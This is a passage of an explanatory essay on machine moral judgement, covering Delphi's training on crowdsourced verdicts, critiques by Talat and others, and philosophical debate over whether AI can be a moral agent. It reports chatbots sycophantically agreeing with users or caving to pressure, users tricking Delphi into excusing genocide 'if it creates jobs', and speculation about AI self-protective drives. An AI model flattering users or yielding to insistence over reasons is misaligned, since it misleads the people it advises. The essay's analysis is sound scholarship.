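# Criticisms of machine moral judgement: moral agency, crowdsourced data and moral debate

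## What machine moral judgement is and what its critics object to

Machine moral judgement is the output of an AI system that calls an action or a state of affairs right, wrong, acceptable or the like. A prominent example is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a short description of a situation and got a short verdict. The verdict was "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child".

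Delphi drew wide press coverage and, before the end of 2021, a critique that rejected the whole project. The critics asked what kind of thing can make moral judgements, whose opinions Delphi had learned from, and what happens to moral debate among people once a machine supplies the answers. Delphi was a research demonstration, but far more people now ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude the same kind of question, and the objections still apply.

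### How Delphi works

Delphi is a language model, a neural network that its makers train on text to predict and produce text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network receives passages with pieces missing and outputs a probability for each possible way to fill the gaps. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the original wording gets a higher probability next time. Nobody teaches the network morality at this stage, so whatever it picks up about right and wrong comes from the way people write.

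A second stage uses labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer that the model ought to give. For Delphi the input is a description of a situation, *s*, and the label is a person's judgement of it, *j*. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the critique that runs through much of this subject, set out the quantity that such training presumably makes as small as possible:

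−Σ log p(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

Here p(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to judgement *j* after reading situation *s*, and the sum runs over all the examples. Suppose an annotator wrote "it's rude" about speaking loudly in a library. This example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gives that reply a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it 0.1. Training reduces the sum, so it pushes the model to give the annotator's reply a higher probability, whether or not the annotator was right.

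Labelling more than a million examples requires crowdsourcing. Researchers split the work into small tasks and post them on an online platform, where crowdworkers do them for a small payment each. According to Talat and colleagues, the judgements in every dataset behind Delphi came from crowdworkers on one such platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The situations came wholly or partly from the discussion site Reddit, many of them from "Am I the Asshole", a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault.

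The Delphi team merged these datasets into one collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, or Norm Bank for short. The fullest account of it is the journal paper of 2025 by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. It lists four sources:

| Dataset | What it holds | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations, each pairing an action with a judgement | 1.5 million |
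| Moral Stories | Short structured stories with a moral and an immoral course of action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts with labels for offensive or prejudiced implications | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios with a clear-cut moral answer | 21,000 |

The total is about 1.7 million items. The team used templates to rewrite the source material, negating rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and reversing their labels, turning descriptions into questions, and combining actions with different amounts of background. One person's judgement can therefore produce several items, so the number of separate human verdicts must be well below 1.7 million.

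The team built Delphi by training UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. UNICORN is a version of T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that was further trained on common-sense questions. The team used it rather than T5-11B itself because moral verdicts often depend on plain facts about the world. For example, it is easy to judge whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, but only if one knows that the electricity could injure the child.

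Users can query Delphi in two modes. In the yes/no mode, the user enters a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees in a few words ("no, women can"). In the free-form mode, the user describes a situation or asks about one, and Delphi classifies the action as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the person) and adds a phrase. For example, it returns "it is considerate" for driving a friend to the airport in the morning, but "it is irresponsible" for doing so without bringing one's licence. The first version of the site also had a mode that ranked two actions, which the team later removed. Neither of the remaining modes gives a reason for the verdict.

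Delphi's "moral judgements" include a fair amount of etiquette and prudence. It judges "throwing a metal ball" with "it's dangerous". It also says "it's bad" of "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", and Talat and colleagues object that a person who does this is unwise, not unethical. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both moral norms and social conventions because they agree with the moral psychologists who find no coherent line between the two.

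The team had two reasons for training on examples instead of programming moral principles. First, principles conflict in ordinary cases. When a lie would spare a loved one's feelings, for example, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people, and there is no agreed formula for deciding which gives way. Second, a researcher who writes the principles has to put a good deal of personal moral opinion into them, whereas a large collection of other people's verdicts leaves less room for it. Some room remains, as the team concede, because somebody still chose the datasets, the templates and the labels.

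### How well Delphi predicts its crowd

Delphi gave the right answer, meaning the crowd's answer, on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples that the team had held back from training. General language models without special tuning scored between 60.2% (OpenAI's GPT-3) and 79.5% (OpenAI's GPT-4).

Jiang and colleagues describe the 92.8% in two slightly different ways. In their main text, it is the rate at which Delphi's predictions match labels given by crowdworkers. In the caption to the chart of the same results, they refer to human annotators who graded a sample of 1,000 test items. In that evaluation, three Mechanical Turk workers marked whether each of Delphi's replies was plausible, and the majority decided. Plausibility is a somewhat looser standard than a match, since a fair-minded grader could accept both "it's okay" and "it's fine, but unusual" for the same situation. Under either description,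 crowdworkers supplied both the training data and the standard for judging Delphi, so the figure measures how well Delphi predicts the judgements of people like them.

The gap between Delphi and the general models is also smaller than it looks. When the researchers put some worked examples into GPT-3's prompt, its score rose from 60.2% to 82.8%, higher than GPT-4's score with no examples. A few dozen lines of text cannot have given GPT-3 a moral education, so the examples more likely showed it what form of answer the test required. Delphi had been trained on more than a million items in that form. In another experiment, Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of the training examples, compared with 93.2% with the full set. Much of what it takes to predict the crowd's judgements therefore seems to have been in the underlying language model before anyone trained it on moral verdicts. Jiang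 and colleagues conclude instead that general training is not enough and that machines need explicit moral teaching. The remaining gap of about ten points between Delphi and the prompted GPT-3 gives them some support.

The newest model in the comparison, GPT-4, dates from 2023. The chatbots that people consult in 2026 are several generations newer, so the 79.5% figure does not indicate how they would do on the same items.

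The bear example shows Delphi adjusting its verdict to context, an ability the team tested separately. They wrote 259 situations in which added context should change the verdict, as when "ignoring a phone call" becomes "ignoring a phone call from my friend with whom I just had a fight". Delphi beat GPT-3 by 16.1 percentage points on this set. Whenever the added context changed people's judgement, it changed Delphi's in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount. This is a respectable result for 2021, and it suggests that Delphi does more than look up one of a few thousand stock answers.

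The team also considered uses for Delphi other than answering the public. After training on 100 further examples from each of two collections of hateful posts, Delphi detected hate speech better than the models they compared it with. They also had Delphi select the most considerate of several candidate sentences from a story-writing model. Human readers rated the resulting stories as kinder and fairer, with no loss in language quality. In uses like these, users don't see Delphi's verdicts, but the verdicts still affect what they get.

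### Launch, critique and the paper of 2025

The website drew far more traffic than its makers expected. Visitors had sent in more than four million queries by the time the team revised its preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). The Guardian, The New York Times, Wired and The Verge all covered it in the autumn of 2021. Many users tried to trick the system, and they found that adding a harmless-sounding purpose to a monstrous act could work. TechRadar's headline was about sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon, which the chatbot had excused on condition that it created jobs. The team later used a similar query, "performing genocide if it creates jobs", when discussing errors that people rarely make. The errors about the bear and the biological weapon seem to have the same cause. Delphi had learned that a good purpose can justify a bad act, but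 it was poor at judging how much a purpose can justify.

The site later added a notice that read "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." Talat and colleagues argue that this doesn't resolve the problem, because the developers built the machine explicitly to produce ethical judgements, and producing such a judgement already means telling people how things ought to be. They circulated a first version of their critique in 2021 and published the full one in 2022 at NAACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Most of the public criticism had focused on particular bad answers, but they said they objected to the task itself, and that any system which generates moral verdicts from text is "unsafe at any accuracy".

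Delphi's makers changed their position somewhat over the following years. Critics had complained that the project represented computer scientists almost exclusively, and the revised preprint lists a moral philosopher, Regina Rini, among its authors. It also has a chapter of replies to objections, including one on whether generating ethical judgements reinforces norms. In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, while in the journal paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they write that its predictions match crowdworkers' labels at the same rate. The journal wording is a descriptive claim about what certain people think, whereas the preprint's could be read as a normative claim about what is right. They also state in the journal paper that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to serve as an authoritative guide for people's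 everyday ethical decisions, and they leave it to theorists and society at large to debate whether a better successor should ever give such advice.

### The three charges

The objections to Delphi, and to machine moral judgement generally, fall under three heads.

One objection is that a language model is not a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Talat and colleagues hold that such models mimic human text without understanding it or meaning to communicate anything. On this view, Delphi's "it's wrong" is a moral judgement only in form.

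Critics argue that crowdsourced opinions are a poor basis for a machine's moral verdicts. Crowdworkers judged one-line descriptions with almost no context, and those who judged for the Norm Bank were mostly white Americans. The critics add that even a perfect sample would not solve the problem, because a population's prevailing opinion can be badly wrong, as it once was about slavery.

Critics also object that machine verdicts get in the way of moral debate among people. No particular person holds the opinion that Delphi gives. The crowdworkers never saw the question, and the developers decline to endorse the answer, so anyone who disagrees has no one to hold accountable or argue with. This matters to the critics because they believe people work out their moral standards by contesting them.

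More accurate prediction would address only part of the second charge and neither of the other two. This is why the critics could say "at any accuracy", and why a newer and better model does not by itself settle the dispute.

### From Delphi to general chatbots

People now take moral questions to the chatbot they already use for everything else, and hardly anyone asks a dedicated morality machine. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of them asked it one moral question a week, the total would pass Delphi's four million queries in five weeks.

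The most direct figures on personal advice, which includes moral advice, come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of this group. Ethics was one of five smaller categories that together made up less than a quarter.

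That category surely understates the moral content. Whether to forgive a partner or report a colleague is a moral question, but the classifier would probably have filed it under relationships or careers. Anthropic describes a recurring pattern in the relationship conversations, in which Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. That is a full machine moral judgement, and the person it condemns has no part in the conversation. The sample covers only Claude's users, who do not represent the population, and another model, which can make mistakes, sorted the conversations.

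When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what they used chatbots for, one in ten named emotional support, which overlaps with moral advice but isn't the same thing. Zheng and colleagues asked about moral advice directly in two surveys in 2025, with 695 American participants in total. They found that more religious people seek it from chatbots more often, chiefly because they seek moral guidance more often from all sorts of sources. So at least some users consult chatbots as well as friends, family and clergy.

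Developers shape chatbots' conduct through written principles and other means, rather than by training them on a bank of crowd verdicts as Delphi was, so the complaint about hasty crowdworkers does not apply to them in the same way. Unlike Delphi, chatbots can also give reasons and answer objections. This seems to be an advantage in moral debate, but they can also give in to objections. Anthropic found that Claude agreed too readily with the user in 9% of guidance conversations where the user did not push back, and in 18% of those where the user did.

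## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Before Delphi existed, philosophers were already debating the claim that a machine cannot be a moral agent, with robots, weapons and hiring software in mind. They still disagree about what a moral agent is and what it would take to build one.

### Agents, patients and things with moral effects

Agency is the capacity to act, but acting for moral reasons and being responsible for one's actions require more. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents because they do things, but not trees, since growing leaves is not an act. A dog cannot, however, deliberate about reasons, and nobody seriously expects it to meet moral standards.

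A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral concern for its own sake. Newborn babies and many animals are moral patients but not moral agents. As Semler (2025) notes in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, philosophers commonly assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but there is no obvious reason to rule out an agent to which nobody owes moral concern. Whether we owe a chatbot moral concern is therefore a different question from whether it can make moral judgements.

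Having moral effects takes even less. A hurricane can ruin thousands of lives without being an agent of any kind. The philosopher James Moor nonetheless used the word "agent" for everything from machines with moral effects up to human beings, and Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, takes his four categories as her starting point:

| Moor's category | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences | A robot jockey that replaces child jockeys in camel races |
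| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built it with ethics in mind | A cash machine |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can identify ethical problems and work out solutions for itself | Disputed |
| Full ethical agent | It has the same abilities, plus consciousness, free will and states such as beliefs that are about something | An ordinary human adult |

Delphi is plainly an ethical impact agent, and anyone who takes its verdicts at face value would probably call it an explicit ethical agent. Véliz claims that explicit and full ethical agents are the same, because only something that can feel can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. If she is right, a machine cannot come close to moral agency by becoming very good at moral problems.

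Véliz's claim is about sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Other writers frame the issue in terms of phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. This notion is broader than sentience because it includes experiences that normally feel neither good nor bad, such as seeing a square. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, separates both from access consciousness, which a being has when information is available to its memory and reasoning. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so she disagrees with Véliz only about whether it also needs felt experience.

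### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically and behaviourally identical to a human being but has no experiences. Philosophers invented it to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical world. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult people and betray them just as we do, but never feel guilt, empathy, pain or pleasure. She thinks that such creatures, though they seem conceivable, are not conceivable as moral agents. In her view, algorithms are their nearest real counterparts, because they already help decide whom firms hire and whom courts jail without feeling anything about it.

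Véliz does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous or morally responsible, or both.
2. Autonomy of the kind that matters to morality requires responsiveness to reasons, and so does moral responsibility.
3. A being responds to moral reasons only if it understands them, which includes grasping what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
4. Only a being with felt experience of pleasure and pain can have this understanding.
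5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

The word "autonomous" is confusing here, because engineers apply it to any machine that runs without constant human control. Véliz considers eight senses of autonomy distinguished by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and finds most of them irrelevant to moral agency. Acting without help isn't enough to make something a moral agent, since a tornado also acts without help. Authenticity isn't required, because a person who distrusts her own convictions and imitates other people is still a moral agent, if a less admirable one. Véliz keeps two senses, self-government and responsiveness to reasons, and argues that nobody can govern herself in the relevant sense without responding to reasons.

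Véliz illustrates what she means by a reason with a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. The person's struggle would give a human helper a reason to act. For the robot, she says, it only triggers an instruction, because the robot has no desire to relieve anyone's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. An algorithm also cannot question the purpose its makers gave it, or resign if that purpose is wrong. Véliz describes advertising software that preys on poor people to find customers for expensive, nearly worthless colleges, for example by looking in the poorest postal codes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans.

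Véliz also has a shorter argument, taken from David Hume, that moral agency requires feeling. Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a sentiment. On this view, a being without feelings would care about nothing. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and it could not act for moral reasons however much it knew about them. This argument does not depend on whether machines can understand morality, so a successful reply to Véliz must also address motivation.

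### Her replies to objections

Véliz acknowledges that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but points out that she cannot prove it of rocks either. She adds that feeling may depend on having a body with a heart that races and skin that sweats, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that algorithms are sentient. Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so they could produce fluent talk of guilt or sympathy whether or not they felt any. A chatbot's reports about its own feelings are therefore weak evidence either way.

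A functionalist about morality would say that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. In reply, Véliz doubts that machines will ever fully match human moral conduct, because she thinks no set of rules captures morality. Programmers can only give a machine proxies. For instance, if they told it not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, it would refuse to vaccinate children. They could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would still be following the proxy and would go wrong in the next case they failed to foresee.

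Delphi's makers largely agreed with Véliz about rules, which is one reason they trained it on examples. This answers her objection to rulebooks, but the problem of proxies remains. Delphi was trained to predict the crowd's label, which is a proxy for what is right. Its answer excusing genocide "if it creates jobs" looks like the sort of failure she predicts, in which a pattern that works in ordinary cases fails in an extreme one.

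Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that if we wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame and become reckless. Punishing the robot instead would be only for show, since locking up a thing that does not value freedom takes away nothing it values. These are good reasons to be careful about whom we blame, but they do not show that machines lack moral agency, because whether a machine is an agent cannot depend on how convenient its agency would be for its manufacturer. Recognising a machine as an agent also does not automatically excuse the people who made or used it, just as someone who hires a killer is still responsible for the murder.

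Véliz rejects two further arguments that a machine could be a moral agent. Some AI researchers expect advanced systems to develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources, and these might seem to be motives. She answers that "drive" is a metaphor for pursuing a programmed goal efficiently and does not imply that the machine feels any urge. Others think that present algorithms fail to qualify only because they are not intelligent enough. She replies with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care nothing for anyone's welfare. She also points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel no remorse and, she thinks, do not appreciate moral reasons as reasons.

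### Deliberation, punishment and right reasons

Himma reaches a similar conclusion from what he presents as the standard account of moral agency, which says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. If an attacker injects someone with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage, the victim does not freely choose what he does next, because the drug directly causes it. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

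Many items on this list describe performance, and current chatbots appear to manage much of it. Consciousness is not on the list, but Himma argues that each capacity presupposes it. He thinks that free choice involves conscious deliberation, and that accountability makes sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame. He also thinks that praise and punishment are rational responses only to a being that can experience them as such.

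Punishment may well be pointless for a being that cannot suffer, but the being might still have done wrong. Semler makes the same argument about praise. If the aim of praise is to make someone happy, praising an agent that cannot be happy is useless, but the agent may still have acted in a way that deserves praise.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), writing about autonomous weapons, share Véliz's doubt that anyone can turn morality into a code for a machine to follow. They also argue that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They compare it with a sociopathic soldier. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war even if he never broke a rule, because it doesn't matter to him that he is about to kill someone. They consider this a serious objection to autonomous weapons, though one that large benefits, such as fewer mistakes, could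 outweigh. Semler replies that the difficulties with codes come from a method of programming and have nothing to do with consciousness, since an agent without feelings need not follow a code.

### Semler's reply

Semler imagines a team that sets out to build a robot moral agent and can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the team could supply each of four capacities that moral agency requires. She accepts that moral agents must respond to moral reasons and understand them, but she disputes the premise that understanding needs felt experience and Véliz's Humean claim that motivation needs it too.

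She begins with action. On the standard philosophical theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and a person can rely on that belief when packing a passport without thinking about it. Wanting a marker in order to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. Many philosophers define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. If they are right, an unfeeling robot could have motives of its own, contrary to Véliz. But the people in these examples are conscious in general, so the examples leave some doubt about whether a mind that feels nothing could have beliefs and desires.

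The next capacity is having moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents, partly because they don't yet have concepts such as wrongness. Semler sets a fairly high standard, on which a being that has a concept must be able to use it accurately and in new combinations, and must probably be able to tell moral norms from mere conventions. Some morally important concepts, such as equality, have no obvious link to feeling. The concept of pain does, but Semler distinguishes the first-person concept, which includes how pain feels, from the third-person concept we use to think about other people's pain. Someone with only the third-person concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations.

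Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. An agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and adjust its decision when the reasons change. Suppose a man can get home faster by a route on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander but not count the injury as a reason to go the other way, so the first two parts are distinct. People usually manage all three with the help of feelings. But a person can also learn that somebody is in pain by reading about it, and can weigh reasons without feeling any pull. Feelings can also mislead, as when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do what is right. Semler concludes that felt emotion is one mechanism for responding to reasons and that others could replace it. She therefore rejects Véliz's claim that an agent must feel the pull of a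 reason to change course.

The two philosophers disagree most about the fourth capacity, moral understanding. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. Véliz would answer that they all depend on some acquaintance with suffering. She grants that nobody needs to have felt every pain, and that a person who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, but she thinks one must know what pain is like in general.

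Semler responds that a little experience contributes much less to understanding than Véliz supposes. Someone who has occasionally been sad does not necessarily understand severe depression, and a depressed friend might well resent the suggestion that she does. Conversely, people who have never fled a war can see why it matters morally that someone is a refugee. We have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we can understand why it would be wrong to cause it. In each case, what seems to matter is knowing that a being suffers and how badly, and one can learn this without having had the same experience.

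Semler acknowledges that these examples weaken the premise without refuting it, because everyone in them can feel something and no existing being has moral understanding with no experience at all. Her claim that such a being could exist is therefore partly speculative. Her argument still shifts the burden of proof to the premise's defenders. They need to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't a sufficient basis for understanding wrongness, and why a slight acquaintance with pain would make the difference across all of morality, including matters such as promises and fair shares.

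On motivation, Semler argues that most philosophers already reject the idea that people do good only for the sake of pleasant feelings. If some people help others simply because it is right, then feelings are not the only thing that can move an agent, and an unfeeling agent could desire that others be well off. This reply is less convincing, because Hume claimed only that motivation needs a sentiment. That is much weaker than the egoist's claim that everybody pursues pleasure, so one can reject egoism and still agree with Hume. A robot might have a state that disposes it to help people without making anything matter to it, but asking whether that state counts as a desire is close to asking the original question again.

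### Mind-less morality and companies

Semler keeps the usual definition of a moral agent and argues that an unfeeling being could meet it. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders more radically proposed a different definition. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, list Floridi and Sanders's three conditions. An agent must interact with its environment, be able to change itself without direct outside influence, and be able to change the way it does this in response to its interactions. None of the conditions mentions beliefs, intentions or feelings, so Floridi and Sanders speak of "mind-less morality".

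They justify this by the level of abstraction at which we describe human moral agents. A detailed description includes brains and emotions, but a more abstract one includes only the structure of behaviour, which machines can share. They add that we never observe other people's mental states directly, so we cannot check whether anyone meets a definition that depends on them. Behdadi and Munthe point out that this last argument does not require a new definition. One could keep the old one and treat anything that behaves like a moral agent as if it had the relevant mental states.

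The conditions also seem too easy to satisfy. A spam filter that retrains itself overnight on what its user has deleted arguably meets all three. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they distinguish accountability from responsibility. In their usage, being accountable for an outcome means being its source, while being responsible for it requires the right intentions. Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. Delphi's critics were asking about a being that can have reasons for its verdicts and answer for them, and the three conditions don't address that.

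Companies are a better test of whether moral agency requires feeling. We blame an oil company as well as its managers for a spill, though the company itself has no sensations. If the company is a moral agent, the premise that moral understanding requires felt experience seems false. Semler recognises that Véliz's defenders can reply that a company makes its decisions through conscious people who know what suffering is. She therefore does not rest her case on companies, and leaves open whether they are moral agents.

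If a company is capable of moral understanding because its members are conscious, Delphi has no equivalent of those members. A company's employees can look at the case in hand and change the decision. Delphi's verdicts also derive from people with feelings, but these crowdworkers judged other situations years earlier and cannot step in when Delphi gets a new one wrong.

### Hard cases

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. It is hard to believe that such a person, having watched others suffer and trying not to cause suffering, cannot fully grasp why it is wrong to burn someone. Véliz need not deny that they can, because they still know grief, humiliation and pleasure. But their case suggests that bodily pain is not essential to moral understanding and that people can learn from others what an injury means, which is much of what Semler claims. Véliz mentions research in which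 psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain tended to be more callous, but psychopaths have many other abnormalities, so this correlation is little evidence about people who differ only in feeling no pain.

Psychopaths fit both theories. Véliz uses them to show that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency. Since psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, she has to add that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and that moral emotions may also be needed. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths might be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly anyway, or they might not be agents because they are bad at governing their conduct by reasons of any kind, which is as much a defect in reasoning as in feeling. While all three explanations remain open, the example of psychopaths cannot settle the dispute about machines.

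The most relevant case in 2026 is a chatbot that revises a moral verdict when given a new fact. A user asks whether it is all right to miss a friend's wedding, and the chatbot says it would be unkind. The user adds that her mother is in hospital, and the chatbot now says she should go to her mother. In 2021 Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it one way or another. At the level of behaviour this is no longer true. The chatbot has picked out a relevant fact, counted it in favour of missing the wedding and revised its verdict, the three things Semler requires. It can also explain the revision and apply the explanation to a funeral or a graduation, as Hills requires for understanding. Delphi could also adjust to added context, but it could not explain its verdicts.

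However, the same chatbot may also revise its verdict when the user merely insists, as Anthropic's figures on Claude suggest. Responding to reasons means changing one's view when the reasons change, but not when only the pressure does. People often fail at this too, so occasional weakness does not disqualify a chatbot. But a single revision in the right direction is weak evidence that it responds to reasons, and a proper test would vary the reasons and the pressure separately.

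Even a perfect score on such a test would not persuade critics who focus on a machine's origin. Behdadi and Munthe describe an argument by the philosopher Deborah Johnson that computer systems, however independently they behave, remain products of human decisions and have only the purposes their designers gave them. It is unclear why this would settle the matter, since upbringing and evolution shaped every human moral agent. The argument is stronger when a developer can retrain a model next month to give the opposite verdict, because it is then hard to see how the first verdict was the model's own.

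Semler herself does not think that existing systems qualify as moral agents. In her article she lists simple chatbots with cash machines among the things that are not moral agents, and she expects a genuine artificial one to be a long way off. In her thesis she argues that large language models cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states on either of two leading theories. On one theory, a thing has beliefs if attributing them is the way to make sense of its behaviour, and on the other, if it contains the right kind of internal representations. She also finds that AI systems have at most a minimal level of the moral competence that an agent would need. She and Véliz therefore agree that the systems of early 2025 are not moral agents, which gives Delphi's critics support from both sides of the debate about consciousness. On Semler's view, better reasoning and more stable goals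 could count in a later model's favour, but Véliz thinks they would make no difference unless the model could feel.

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking whether machines can be moral agents, because participants in the debate use key terms so differently that it is often unclear whether they disagree. (They cite Himma for the view that moral agency may not need consciousness, although he argues that the conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness.) They would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices such as blaming and holding responsible. This is sensible advice for a court or a hospital. But Véliz replies to proposals of this kind that we ask about agency because practical matters depend on it. If a machine is not a moral agent, some person has to take responsibility for what it does.

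### What follows if the sceptics are right

Even if no language model is a moral agent, its outputs could still be accurate. A calculator gets sums right without understanding arithmetic, and "it's wrong to torture a cat for fun" is true whether Delphi or a philosopher writes it. One may prefer to say that Delphi produced a sentence rather than made a judgement, but that wording does not affect how often it matched its crowd, or whether the crowd was right. The argument from agency therefore cannot show on its own that machine moral judgements are false or unreliable.

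A machine's lack of moral agency can be a reason to suspect its judgements. If Véliz is right that a system without understanding only ever follows proxies, such a system should do well on familiar cases and fail strangely on unusual ones. Researchers can test this prediction by examining the system's errors, without first settling what it feels. A calculator is easy to check because everyone agrees on how to do the sum by other means. Moral verdicts are harder to check, so people may be tempted to rely on the trustworthiness of the source instead, which makes the source's agency seem more important to accuracy than it is.

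Agency matters more when a machine makes a decision than when it only describes one. Semler argues in her thesis that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable, because what ought to have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. On this argument, a hospital that lets software choose which patient gets the last bed has removed the moral agent from the choice. A doctor who considers the software's recommendation and then chooses can still act for reasons she understands, so a moral agent is still making the choice. Most people who ask a chatbot moral questions are formally in the doctor's position, but someone who follows its recommendations without considering the reasons for them is much closer to the hospital's.

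## Whether a machine's moral word can be taken

A machine's moral verdict can be true even if the machine is not a moral agent, but that does not settle whether anyone should believe the verdict because the machine gave it. On factual questions, people usually judge a source by its record. If a forecaster gets the weather right nine days out of ten, people have good reason to believe her forecast for tomorrow, whatever her character. Several philosophers think that moral advice requires something besides a good record. If they are right, nobody should simply take Delphi's word on a moral question, even if the crowd whose judgements it predicts were always right.

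### A father on life support

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man, Adam, who has to decide about his father's medical care. The father, Zack, is in a coma after a car crash and has left no instructions. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack spent his career as a philosopher arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he often favoured those close to him. Adam loves him and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about an app that reproduces the advice a panel of professional ethicists would give. Its makers trained it on ethics journals and interviews with such experts. Adam installs it, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

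Sparrow published this nine months before Delphi went online. His imaginary app is much like Delphi, except that it learned from ethicists instead of crowdworkers.

Sparrow compares Adam with two other people who take advice. Brian is bad at compound interest and uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost. Charles takes his car to a garage that a friend recommends and does what the engineer there tells him. Neither seems shallow, and both would be foolish to ignore the advice. If it turned out to be wrong, they could console themselves that they had chosen sensibly on the information they had. Adam could not console himself in this way, because if he later came to think that he should have kept his father alive, his remorse would be about his own decision, however good the app was. Sparrow calls his behaviour a caricature of moral reasoning.

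Sparrow thinks some moral answers are better than others, since otherwise Adam would have had nothing to agonise about. He therefore rejects the idea that the contrast arises because morality is only a matter of opinion, with nothing for an expert to know. He doesn't object to asking for advice, which can show that a person takes a decision seriously. He also accepts that much useful advice in moral dilemmas concerns plain facts, such as what Zack's life would be like if he survived, and that it doesn't matter who supplies them.

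His own explanation comes from Raimond Gaita, an Australian philosopher who once taught him and who writes of "the personal in ethics". On Gaita's view, a moral problem belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum does not. Anyone competent could do Brian's calculation for him, but no one else can decide for Adam what to do about his father. Adam cannot pass on the responsibility for his decision, which may still be wrong, and his character is part of what we assess when we assess his reasoning. Tiredness may cause a mistake in arithmetic, but we can describe the mistake without mentioning the tiredness. A sentimental decision is different because, according to Gaita, the sentimentality is itself a way of being wrong.

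Gaita also holds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Suppose a woman who once had to make the same choice about her husband tells Adam that he will have to live with either answer. Her remark could change how he sees the decision. The same sentence from a glib acquaintance would probably irritate him, and printed on a tea towel it would be a platitude. In Gaita's phrase, she can "stand behind" her words. Sparrow calls this moral authority, and he thinks we recognise it through faces, bodies and tones of voice as well as what we know of someone's past.

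Put together, the argument runs as follows:

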